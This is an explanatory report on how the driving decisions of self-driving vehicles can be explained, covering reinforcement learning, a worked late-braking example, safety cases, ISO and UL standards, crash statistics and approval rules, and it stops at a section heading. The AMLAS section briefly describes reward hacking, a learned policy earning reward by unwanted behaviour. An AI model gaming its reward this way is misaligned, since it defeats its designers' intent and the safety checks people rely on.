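# Explaining the decisions of self-driving vehicles: safety cases, legal requirements and explainable reinforcement learning

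## Driving policies and what it means to explain them

A self-driving vehicle uses software to steer, accelerate, brake and respond to traffic without a human driving it. In older designs, engineers wrote much of that software as explicit rules. Many newer designs use a neural network that learned to drive from recordings of human drivers, from trial and error in simulation, or from both. The reasons for a manoeuvre then lie in millions of numerical weights, and nobody can find them by reading the code. But manufacturers have to persuade authorities that a vehicle is safe, and after a crash, investigators and judges want to know why the vehicle did what it did. Explaining a driving decision means giving these people a true account of its causes that they can understand.

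### Automated driving systems

Lawmakers and engineers call the part of the vehicle that does the driving an automated driving system (ADS). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, defines an ADS as the hardware and software that can together perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. This task covers all real-time driving functions, including steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

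An ADS does this only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its makers designed it to work. An ODD might cover the mapped streets of one city, by day and night, in any weather except heavy snow. This limit matters for explanation because a bad decision outside the ODD raises the question of why the system was driving there.

The usual scale of driving automation comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering society SAE. It has six levels, and the term automated driving system (ADS) applies to the top three. At Level 0, the human does all the driving. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both while a human supervises. At Level 3, the system drives but can request that a human take over. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to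 take over within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for, and a Level 5 system has no ODD limit. The level depends on the role the design gives the person, regardless of what the person actually does, so a driver who ignores the road with Level 1 cruise control engaged is still the driver.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) shows how little we can tell about a car's software from its automation level. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) puts it in a category often labelled "L2++", in which the car can carry out a whole trip but the human stays responsible and must be ready to intervene. It is therefore not strictly an ADS, but its learned driving behaviour is as hard to explain as that of a Level 4 robotaxi.

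### Modular pipelines and end-to-end models

For more than two decades, most developers built the driving software as a chain of modules. In the version that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, a localisation module matches sensor readings to a map to work out where the car is. Perception finds and classifies the objects around it. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, planning computes a trajectory, and control turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The modules usually pass on information that a person can inspect, such as a box labelled "pedestrian" with a position and a speed. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this the main advantage of the design, since engineers can pinpoint the module that malfunctioned.

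The divisions between modules are also a weakness of the modular design. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a perception module may be optimised for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that its simplified output leaves out information the sensors had captured. An end-to-end system avoids this by using one learned model to turn sensor data into driving decisions, and training the whole model towards the final driving behaviour. Tesla adopted this approach in 2024, when version 12 of its software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, said that Tesla had liked the modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug", but had found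 human values very hard to write down as code.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, objects to the pure form of the design. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" when a model goes straight from pixels to steering commands. Waymo is describing a competitor's approach and recommending its own, but the two companies agree on the narrow point about debugging.

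In practice, the designs now overlap. Guan and colleagues note that many systems called "end-to-end" keep structured intermediate steps, and differ from a pipeline mainly in that training couples those steps to the final driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a hybrid. Its components exchange learned embeddings (long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning) alongside readable items such as objects and road-map elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory before the car follows it. According to Nikkei Business's 2026 report on the *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit 2026*, Nvidia runs two complete stacks, a classical one and a reasoning model, which each generate a trajectory, and an arbitration layer selects between them.

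A hybrid gives an analyst an object list to read, but if the planner also receives embeddings, a pedestrian's presence on the list does not prove that the pedestrian influenced the trajectory. Where a checking layer or an arbiter can intervene, the analyst also has to establish which component produced the manoeuvre before asking why.

### A car that brakes too late

In an invented example, a car travels at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h) towards a pedestrian crossing. A pedestrian stands beside a parked van, and the car's sensors can detect the pedestrian once the car is 30 m from the stop line. The car coasts, losing negligible speed, until it is 10 m from the line, and only then brakes, at 6 m/s².

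A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Here the stopping distance is 144/12 = 12 m, but the car has only 10 m. The square of its speed at the line is 144 − 2 × 6 × 10 = 24, so it crosses at about 4.9 m/s (nearly 18 km/h) and stops 2 m past the line.

Braking at the same rate a sixth of a second earlier would have stopped the car at the line. Braking from 30 m would have needed only 2.4 m/s², which most passengers would hardly notice. So the interesting part of the event is the 1.7 seconds of coasting, when the car could have braked gently but did not.

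### What a driving policy is

A vehicle's driving policy is the function that turns what it perceives into a manoeuvre, a trajectory or control commands. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard formulation, which comes from reinforcement learning. At each time step the world is in a state s, which in the example includes the car's speed, its distance from the line and the pedestrian's position. The car takes an action a, such as coasting or braking. The world then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a, and the system receives a reward r, a number that scores what just happened. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Real cars never observe the full state, since a van can hide a person and no sensor measures an intention to cross, so in practice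 the policy works from observations that reveal only part of it.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks them at every step, and the action value adds up what remains:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen if the car takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. If Q(s, brake) is higher than Q(s, coast), braking is the better choice by the standard the designers wrote into the reward.

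That standard can go wrong unnoticed, as some made-up figures for the late-braking car show. Suppose the software decides ten times a second, slowing gently from 30 m loses 3 points for the delay, entering the crossing with a pedestrian on it loses 100, and this pedestrian has a one in ten chance of stepping out. The car reaches the line about 28 steps after it could first have detected the person. With γ = 0.99, the expected penalty for coasting is 10 × 0.99²⁸, or about 7.5 points, so gentle braking scores better. With γ = 0.95 and everything else unchanged, the penalty falls to about 2.4 points, so coasting scores better (ignoring any penalty for the hard braking at the end).

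Some systems do not keep a Q that an analyst could look up. Li and colleagues distinguish value-based methods, which estimate Q and pick the action with the highest value, from policy-based methods, which adjust the policy directly. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) together with a value estimate (the critic). The car needs only the actor to drive, so the developer may have kept the critic, whose estimates would show how the system rated coasting against braking, off the vehicle.

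### Imitating drivers and learning by reward

A network can learn a policy in two main ways. In imitation learning, developers train it on recordings of competent human driving to predict what the human did. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network learns without examples to copy by acting, usually in simulation, receiving rewards and penalties, and adjusting its policy to obtain more reward over time.

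Imitation produces natural, predictable driving with fairly few resources, and Guan and colleagues report that it remains more common than RL in end-to-end research. Its known defect is that small errors take the car into situations that good drivers rarely get into, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover and the errors compound. The quality of the demonstrations also limits how well the car can learn to drive. RL can exceed that limit because it optimises safety or progress instead of resemblance to a human, but its performance depends on the quality of the reward and the simulator.

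Developers therefore tend to combine imitation and RL. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a two-phase approach in which imitation supplies a baseline and RL then works on rare and dangerous cases. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, criticise doing this in sequence, because the RL phase can make the policy drift and still depends on the imitation policy it started from. Their own system uses imitation and RL in parallel. Tesla's public descriptions are consistent with the two-phase approach. Its *Article 39* page, on why the system does not fit existing European rules, describes a network that learns to imitate safe, high-quality human driving, and the release notes in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) list an upgraded RL stage of training. Waymo used to rely heavily on manual driving data and now trains its system with RL in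 simulation, using a second AI model, the Critic, to judge the driving. A few researchers do without the human trajectories. *DriveZero* (2026) trains its driving policy from scratch by RL, in simulated traffic built from real driving logs, and uses that policy as the teacher for one that drives from cameras.

How the car was trained may explain why it braked late. If it learned by imitation, it may coast because the drivers in its recordings coasted. If it learned by RL, the cause may be the reward or how the simulated pedestrians behaved. If a smaller onboard model was trained to copy a larger teacher model, as at Waymo, the copying may have introduced the fault.

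### Transparency, interpretability, explanation and records

A demand for "transparency" in automated driving can refer to four different things, and a manufacturer can supply one without the others.

Transparency of the development process covers how developers built the system, including what data they collected, how they tested it and who approved its release. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) calls for training data that outsiders can check for bias and errors. Complete records of the development process may still not explain why a vehicle braked late on a particular occasion.

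A policy is interpretable if a person can read and follow its structure, for instance a small decision tree with a branch for "pedestrian within 30 m of the line". In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024) treat interpretability as a property of the model itself and use "explainability" only for an operation that someone performs on the model afterwards.

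That operation yields a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. It might be a heat map over the camera image or a simpler model that mimics the network. Post-hoc methods are attractive because they work on systems that weren't designed to be interpretable. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, notes that this makes them valuable in legal proceedings, where the need to explain arises after the fact, but that critics often accuse them of giving false explanations, and both points also apply to cars.

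A record of events shows what happened and when. A draft UN regulation on automated driving, circulated in July (United Nations, 2026), would require vehicles to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which must keep safety-relevant data available for oversight (UN News, 2026). For the car at the crossing, a record could give the time of braking to a fraction of a second, but it would include a reason only if the system had computed one and someone had decided to store it.

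### Faithfulness and contrastive questions

A post-hoc explanation can be wrong because it comes from outside the policy. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what actually produced the decision. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls much the same idea fidelity and distinguishes it from relevance to a particular audience and low mental effort for the reader. The distinction is useful because these qualities can conflict. "The van hid the pedestrian" is short and relevant, and most people would accept it. But an engineer can rerun the scene in simulation without the van, and if the car still coasts to 10 m, the explanation was unfaithful.

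Simplifying a policy to make it readable can also make it less faithful to the original. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and repeatedly finds this trade-off in the simple stand-in models that researchers fit to a neural policy. In one study, deeper decision trees came closer to the original agent's performance but were harder to read. A stand-in that agrees with the policy in 99 states out of 100 may still be wrong about the state that led to a crash.

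A "why" question also needs a comparison before it has a definite answer. A contrastive question has the form "why action A rather than action B?", and its answer depends on the choice of B. Suppose the late-braking car has a checking layer like Waymo's. It may have braked at 10 m rather than driven on because the checking layer predicted a collision and overrode the policy. But the policy alone explains why it coasted at 30 m rather than slowing gently. One way to answer a contrastive question is with a counterfactual, which involves changing one thing, such as the pedestrian's position, and seeing whether the decision changes. Saulières notes that RL researchers have produced comparatively few explanations of this type.

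### Who asks, and what they ask

The people who want an explanation of the same event are after different things.

| Who asks | Question about the late braking | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What do we change so that the car slows from 30 m? | The component, reward term or training data at fault |
| Safety assessor | Where else in the ODD could the same cause produce late braking? | A general account of the policy, with tests of it |
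| Approval authority | Does this vehicle type still meet the requirements? | Evidence measured against each requirement |
| Crash investigator | What did the system detect and do, and what would have prevented the event? | Records, and reruns of the scene with one thing changed |
| Court | Did a defect or a breach of duty cause the harm, and whose was it? | Causes that an expert can defend under challenge |
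| Passenger | Has the car noticed that person, and will it stop? | A prompt, simple and truthful signal |

The assessor's work feeds into a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a safety case, the cause of one event matters less than the range of situations in which the same cause would act again. The passenger needs an answer within about a second and would not be helped by seeing a reward function. Faithfulness is the only quality that all six need, though the passenger and the court are the least able to check it.

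### Several possible answers to one "why?"

The car in the example could have braked late without any malfunction. The European Commission's regulation distinguishes hazards caused by malfunctions from hazards that arise "without system faults", such as a missed detection, and the example fits the second description. There are still at least four possible causes, and each would produce the same record of speed and braking.

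The system may have detected the pedestrian only when the car was 10 m from the line. In that case, the policy responded at once and the fault is in perception. A pipeline's object list would show this directly. With an end-to-end model, an analyst can alter the image, for example by erasing the pedestrian, and check whether the output changes.

The system may instead have detected the pedestrian in time but undervalued the danger. In the calculation with γ = 0.95, the policy had learned exactly the objective its designers specified, but that objective was wrong, so more training data would not fix the problem. To find such a cause, an analyst has to break the reward into its components and compare the values of coasting and braking.

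Another possibility is that the reward was sound but the policy learned the wrong thing from its training data. If people standing beside parked vans in that data were nearly always unloading them, the policy may act as though one in fifty of them steps into the road, when the true figure at this crossing is one in ten. With γ = 0.99, this lowers the expected penalty for coasting from 7.5 points to 1.5, so the car coasts. The evidence for this is in the recordings or the simulator, and the remedy is different training data.

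An incorrect traffic rule in the software could have the same effect. Many systems check their plans against explicit rules, and this system's rule might require the car to yield only to people already on the crossing, even though local law also protects people waiting to step onto it. An analyst would then compare the coded rule with the statute and might not need to examine the neural network.

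*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups methods for explaining RL in a similar way, by whether they work on input features, states, the training dataset or the whole model. The type of method limits which errors it can reveal. For example, highlighting parts of an image cannot show that the discount factor was badly chosen, and tracing training examples will not show that someone misread a statute.

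The causes can also combine. If the car had detected the pedestrian only at 15 m but braked at once, it would have stopped 3 m short of the line. If it had detected the pedestrian at 30 m and hesitated for 0.4 seconds, it would have lost about 5 m and still stopped easily. Late detection and hesitation together leave the car about 10 m to brake, roughly 2 m less than it needs.

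## How explanations serve as evidence in a safety case

No single test can show that a self-driving car is safe enough to release, so the argument in a safety case has to combine test results, hazard analyses, design decisions and road data. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) make the conclusion of a safety case specific to a given application in a given operating environment. An explanation of the driving policy can be part of the evidence if it is true and necessary to the argument.

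### The parts of a safety case

A safety case begins with a claim, such as "this car does not put pedestrians at unreasonable risk". That claim is too broad to test, so the author keeps splitting it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning for why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. The context is where the claim applies, for instance only within the ODD. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing the claims, argument, evidence and context as linked boxes, with further boxes for assumptions and justifications.

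The argument can fail even when the evidence is sound. For example, a thousand successful tests in daylight support a claim about night driving only if there is reason to think darkness makes no difference.

Counter-evidence is anything that makes a claim less credible, such as a near miss or a failed test. The author has to show why it does not defeat the claim, or else narrow the claim or give it up.

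### A small safety case for the crossing

Suppose the developer of the late-braking car had written a safety case before putting it on the road. The context is dry city streets by day, at up to 12 m/s, and the developer assumes that the sensors can detect a partly hidden pedestrian from 30 m. To make "yields in good time" testable, the developer decides that the car should never need to brake harder than 3 m/s² for a pedestrian it could have detected. Stopping from 12 m/s at that rate takes 144/6 = 24 m, so the car must start braking at least 24 m from the line, within half a second of the pedestrian coming into view.

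| Claim, from the top down | Ordinary evidence | What knowledge of the policy's reasons could add |
|---|---|---|
| The car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians at crossings | The claims below | Nothing directly |
| The developer has found the situations in which the car might not yield | Hazard workshops, crash data, test drives | Finding hazards: if the policy relies on some cue, scenes without that cue are suspect |
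| The car detects partly hidden pedestrians from 30 m | Detection rates on labelled images | Little |
| The policy starts braking by 24 m in the test scenes | 1,000 simulated scenes, all passed | Nothing, since the results stand by themselves |
| The policy yields to partly hidden pedestrians for the right reason | Reruns with one thing changed | Extending the test results to untested scenes |
| If the car yields late, the developer can find and remove the cause | Records and reruns of the event | Finding root causes |
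| A retrained version still satisfies the claims above | The same tests again | Justifying the new version: what changed in the policy, and what did not |

The safety case needs the claim about the right reason even though the car has passed 1,000 tests with partly hidden pedestrians. Suppose that in all 1,000 scenes the pedestrian was walking towards the road, and the policy learned to brake for people who are walking. It would pass every test. On the road, the car then meets a pedestrian standing still beside a van and coasts until the pedestrian takes a step, when the car is 10 m from the line. The test results were correct for walking pedestrians, but the developer applied them to standing ones without a good reason.

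"The right reason" needs a testable definition. Here it could mean that the policy slows because a person near the crossing might step out. If so, removing the person from the scene should stop the car from slowing, while making the person stand still, or replacing the van with a hedge, should make little difference. The developer can test each of these changes in simulation. These reruns also test performance, but the developer chooses them to separate one possible reason from another. If the response depends on the person and not on the van, a thousand scenes with vans also provide some evidence about scenes with hedges or bus shelters that nobody has simulated.

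Knowing what a policy responds to also helps the developer check a fix. Suppose the policy relies on movement to detect pedestrians, so the developer adds standing pedestrians to the simulator and trains it again. Retraining can change every weight in the network, so the new version might have a different fault, such as slowing for any parked van even when no one is there. A version with that fault would pass both the old tests and the new ones. Comparing what each version responds to would show whether retraining removed the reliance on movement without introducing another fault of this kind.

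### Which explanations can support the claim

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, set out a reusable argument for the claim that a model is "sufficiently interpretable" for its purpose. The developer has to show that the method supplies the type of explanation the claim needs and is faithful enough to the model, that the explanation reaches the right audience at the right time and in the right setting, and that its format suits that audience. Ward and Habli suggest that a medical system may have to give the clinician an explanation of every diagnosis, while a self-driving car may need to provide one only after an incident. For the claim about partly hidden pedestrians, the audience is an assessor who works before release and can spend days on a long technical explanation, so the developer has no good reason to make the explanation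 less faithful in order to shorten it.

An explanation can also have the wrong form to serve as evidence. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) derives 19 criteria for evidence from three ISO standards and the AMLAS guidance, spread over seven stages of development and use. It then assesses whether each of six kinds of explanation could satisfy each criterion in principle. For example, one criterion for hazard identification is a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each input contributed to an output, returns a ranked list. Even an accurate ranking does not show that an input condition led to the hazardous behaviour.

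A structural causal model, a graph whose arrows stand for cause and effect, earned all 8 available points for hazard identification, while the best non-causal method earned 3. Causal methods also led by half the available points in incident investigation and data management, but had no advantage at the other four stages. The scores are contestable because Priyadershi and colleagues, who all work for Nvidia, scored the methods themselves and interpreted the standards' requirement for causes strictly, as a requirement to know what would happen if someone intervened. They acknowledge that other interpretations would favour causal methods less.

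Their own trial shows that an explanation can have the right form and still omit causes. They took 1,996 real driving clips, degraded the images in seven ways, such as adding fog or changing the brightness, and fitted a causal model to the effects on a driving system. At their main statistical setting, the model found a causal path to the car's trajectory for only three of the seven, while a plain comparison of clean and degraded clips found an effect for all seven. In one clip, extra brightness threw the planned trajectory off by 32 m, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the causes, and the causal model's diagnosis pointed to a downstream symptom. An assessor could not tell from a causal diagram like this in a safety case that more than half the causes were missing.

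### What the standards require

UN rules on automated driving require a safety case, but the standards and guidance for building one are voluntary. None of those covered below includes a general requirement that developers explain each decision of a learned policy.

| Document | Subject | What bears on a policy's reasons | Status of explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Hazards from malfunctions | Safety requirements and evidence at each step of development | No specific requirement for learned policies |
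| ISO 21448:2022 | Hazards without a malfunction | Analysis of the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour | Implied at most |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | AI in road vehicles | Analysis of AI errors and their causes | Suggested, in an annex |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Safety of ADSs as a whole | An annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to ADSs | As in ISO/PAS 8800 |
| UL 4600, third edition (2023) | Safety cases for vehicles without human supervision | Topics that the case must address, including machine learning | Left to the developer's argument |
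| AMLAS (2021) | Learned components | Safety requirements for the model, with evidence for each | Required only if safety depends on it |

ISO 26262 fits the late-braking car badly, because the car could brake late without anything in it having broken. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, list the lack of interpretability among four known problems with using machine learning in automotive software. Under ISO 21448, which fits better, the stationary pedestrian is a triggering condition, and the policy's reliance on movement is the functional insufficiency that the condition exposes. To find such pairs, an engineer needs to know something about why the policy acts as it does, though testing and expert judgement may be enough to find many of the pairs.

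ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), comes closest to requiring an explanation. Priyadershi and colleagues read it as describing a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or insufficiency, which leads to an AI error and then to hazardous behaviour. Its binding clauses on safety analysis require developers to identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies in that chain but do not prescribe a method, so a developer might use an explanation technique or rely on engineers' analysis of failed tests. Annex D names explainability as a safety-related property, but the contents list marks that annex as informative, which in ISO's usage means that it sets no requirements.

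The suggestion can become binding within one project. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving AI safety requirements from safety properties, among other inputs. A developer who picks explainability from the list and writes it into the requirements then has to supply evidence for it. ISO says it leaves so much to the developer because AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for anyone to write detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) judges the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for vehicles that contain language models.

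UL 4600, an American standard, covers the safety case itself. Its scope, as listed in the GlobalSpec standards catalogue, includes the effects of biased or incomplete training data. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports that the third edition extended the scope to autonomous trucks. Underwriters Laboratories' *Intent and key principles* describes a "claim-based approach" that prescribes the topics a case must address. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who led the standard's drafting, told Mobility Engineering Technology that "we're not standardizing the product" (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*). Under the claim-based approach, a developer has to support a claim about the policy's reasons if the safety case relies on one, but can build a case without one.

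### AMLAS and reinforcement learning

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives more practical help with learned components. It has six stages: setting the scope, writing the safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage ends by producing part of the argument for the safety case. The process produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system.

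One example in the AMLAS guidance is a pedestrian crossing. The system-level requirement is that, 50 m from the crossing, the car identifies pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. Engineers translate this into measurable requirements, such as detecting any person in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and drawing boxes no more than 10% larger than the pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues note that this translation leaves a gap between what people mean and what the numbers measure. The late-braking car had such a gap in its requirement, which did not cover whether the pedestrian was walking.

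Under AMLAS, the safety requirements "shall always" cover performance and robustness, which is how well the model performs on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. Interpretability is a "soft constraint" and counts as a safety requirement only if the developer can link it clearly to a safety outcome. The safety case for the crossing has such a link, because the developer relies on the policy's reasons to extend the test results. AMLAS would therefore require at least one verification activity for the claim about reasons, as for any other safety requirement.

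The original AMLAS guidance focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it to reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples to inspect, so the developer has to justify the simulator, the training plan and the reward function instead. Imrie and colleagues also warn of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward by doing something nobody wanted, such as delivering its goods while always driving in reverse.

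They tried the method on a small simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its goal before running out of energy on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle on no more than 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached its goal 60.2% of the time and averaged 15.9 steps in unsafe zones. A separate verification team got similar results in 500 random trials, then ran 250 that started close to the obstacle. In those, the success rate fell to 57.6%, which could easily be chance in so few trials, but the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, over the limit of 20.

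This result supports both sides of the argument about explanations. The team found the weakness with a well-chosen test, without needing insight into the policy. But the test didn't show why the vehicle did badly near obstacles, and Imrie and colleagues could only advise going back to the training and test plans. Knowing the cause would have shown the developers what to change.

### Why not rely on performance alone?

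If a fleet drives far enough with few enough crashes, explaining its decisions may seem unnecessary. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) takes a similar approach to evidence. It proposes statistical methods and finds that they largely apply whatever technology the vehicle uses, though problems such as a model fitting its training data too closely need extra care.

The difficulty is that the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

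e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate is about 3/n per mile. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this rule to the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet has to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A single death raises the bound to about 4.74/n and the required distance to about 435 million miles.

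The rule also applies to simulated tests. The late-braking car's 1,000 successes put its failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for scenes drawn the same way as the test scenes. They give no bound for scenes with standing pedestrians, because the test scenes contained none.

### What the record of a driverless fleet shows

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about the distance in RAND's calculation. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

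| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| An injury, in a collision with a pedestrian | 0.03 | 0.34 | −93% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, compared with 58 predicted by the benchmark. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 extends only to about 9, less than a sixth of the benchmark figure. There were 7 pedestrian injury crashes, compared with about 93 predicted.

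The data show that this fleet crashed much less often over this period than the average human driver on the same roads. But Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes. It does not report them separately, so outsiders cannot apply the rule of three to its published totals. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than an attentive, sober driver would be. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.

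Fatal crashes are too rare to provide much data, so Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of real ones from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, but it relies on the simulation being realistic.

### What a software update does to the record

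The rule of three assumes a constant rate, and a software update can change that rate. Waymo's totals pool all its software releases. The company says that splitting them by release would weaken the statistics, that researchers have long pooled versions of safety systems, and that recent driving makes up most of the miles. These are reasonable grounds for using the totals to measure the effect of the whole service, but not for treating them as a test of the latest release.

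Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, a new release would need well over a year to cover 275 million miles, and the company would probably have replaced it by then. More common types of crash take fewer miles to assess. If a new release drove about 9 million miles, or a little over two weeks, without injuring a pedestrian, that would show that it injures pedestrians less often than the human benchmark. Showing that it is no worse than its predecessor would take about 116 million miles without a pedestrian injury, and a release exactly as safe as the old one would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one.

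An update that made the car three times as likely to hit a standing pedestrian could go unnoticed in the crash figures for months. When deciding whether to release an update, developers therefore have to rely mainly on other evidence, such as simulation, track tests and what they know about how the policy has changed. AMLAS requires developers to repeat its deployment stage for every update, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on retraining, revalidation and reapproval.

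### Where developers and safety engineers disagree

Waymo says that its safety case, not crash statistics alone, supports the claim that its system is "safe enough". It completes the safety case before releasing a configuration of the system, then uses road data to check whether the process worked. It also uses the fleet's performance to answer doubts about the software's competence. It says that its fleet regularly encounters pedestrians who suddenly appear from behind parked cars, and that its crash rates would not be so low if the software could not handle many such situations. This argument is strong for situations that common, but weaker for a new city or a new release, where the past record is good evidence only if there are good reasons to expect it to continue.

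Koopman, quoted by Underwriters Laboratories, praises the safety-case approach for its "flexibility", which leaves room for new technology. Independent safety engineers tend to give explanations a supporting role. *AMLAS* puts performance first, and *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety alone. Atakishiyev and colleagues, who study explainable driving systems, see a larger role for explanations than most. They argue that researchers have treated explanations mainly as a way to win public trust and have neglected what they could contribute to safety analysis.

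The main objection to using explanations as evidence is that a false one can make a safety case worse. Suppose the late-braking car's developer shows the assessor a heat map in which a standing pedestrian glows brightly. The assessor accepts that the policy responds to people whether or not they are walking, and agrees to skip the tests with standing pedestrians. If the heat map is wrong, the assessor has agreed to skip the tests that would have exposed the fault. Without an explanation, the assessor could still have seen that those tests were missing.

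Ward and Habli cite research showing that even explanations that closely match a model can mislead users, because they may not capture causes, several quite different explanations can match equally well, and small changes in the input can alter them. They therefore make faithfulness a separate claim with its own evidence. Priyadershi and colleagues suggest that methods that cannot show causes can still flag possible triggers for engineers to investigate.

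For the crossing, the developer could use the heat map to predict the policy's behavior. If the policy responds to the person, it should start braking by 24 m when the pedestrian stands still, and it should not brake when only the van is there. The developer would run both tests and report all results, including failures, in the safety case. The assessor can then rely on the heat map as far as its predictions have held up, but has no reason to cancel a test because of it.

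## What vehicle approval rules require manufacturers to explain

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a manufacturer needs type approval, an official certificate for the vehicle type, before its cars can drive on public roads. In the United States, the manufacturer itself certifies that its cars meet the legal requirements.

The law can require a manufacturer to "explain" a car in three ways: document how the system works, justify the claim that it is safe, or give the reason for a single decision. For the late-braking car, the documentation would describe the sensors, the network and the ODD, and the justification would include the 1,000 simulated tests. A manufacturer could supply both without knowing why the car coasted for 1.7 seconds. Most regimes require documentation and justification in some form, but hardly any require the reason for a single decision.

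| Regime | Document how the system works | Justify its safety | Explain a single driving decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Yes, in the safety case | Yes, with an audit and tests | No general duty |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Yes | Yes, with an audit and tests | No general duty |
| EU AI Act | Only through later vehicle rules | Only through later vehicle rules | Article 86 does not reach driving |
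| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Only the logic of certain decisions about people | No | Doubtful |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Details left to secondary legislation | Yes, the car must drive "safely and legally" | No general duty |
| US federal law | No approval file | The manufacturer certifies its own cars | No general duty |
| California | Yes, including the ODD | Yes, partly by self-certification | Only for some events during testing |

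### The two UN instruments and their legal force

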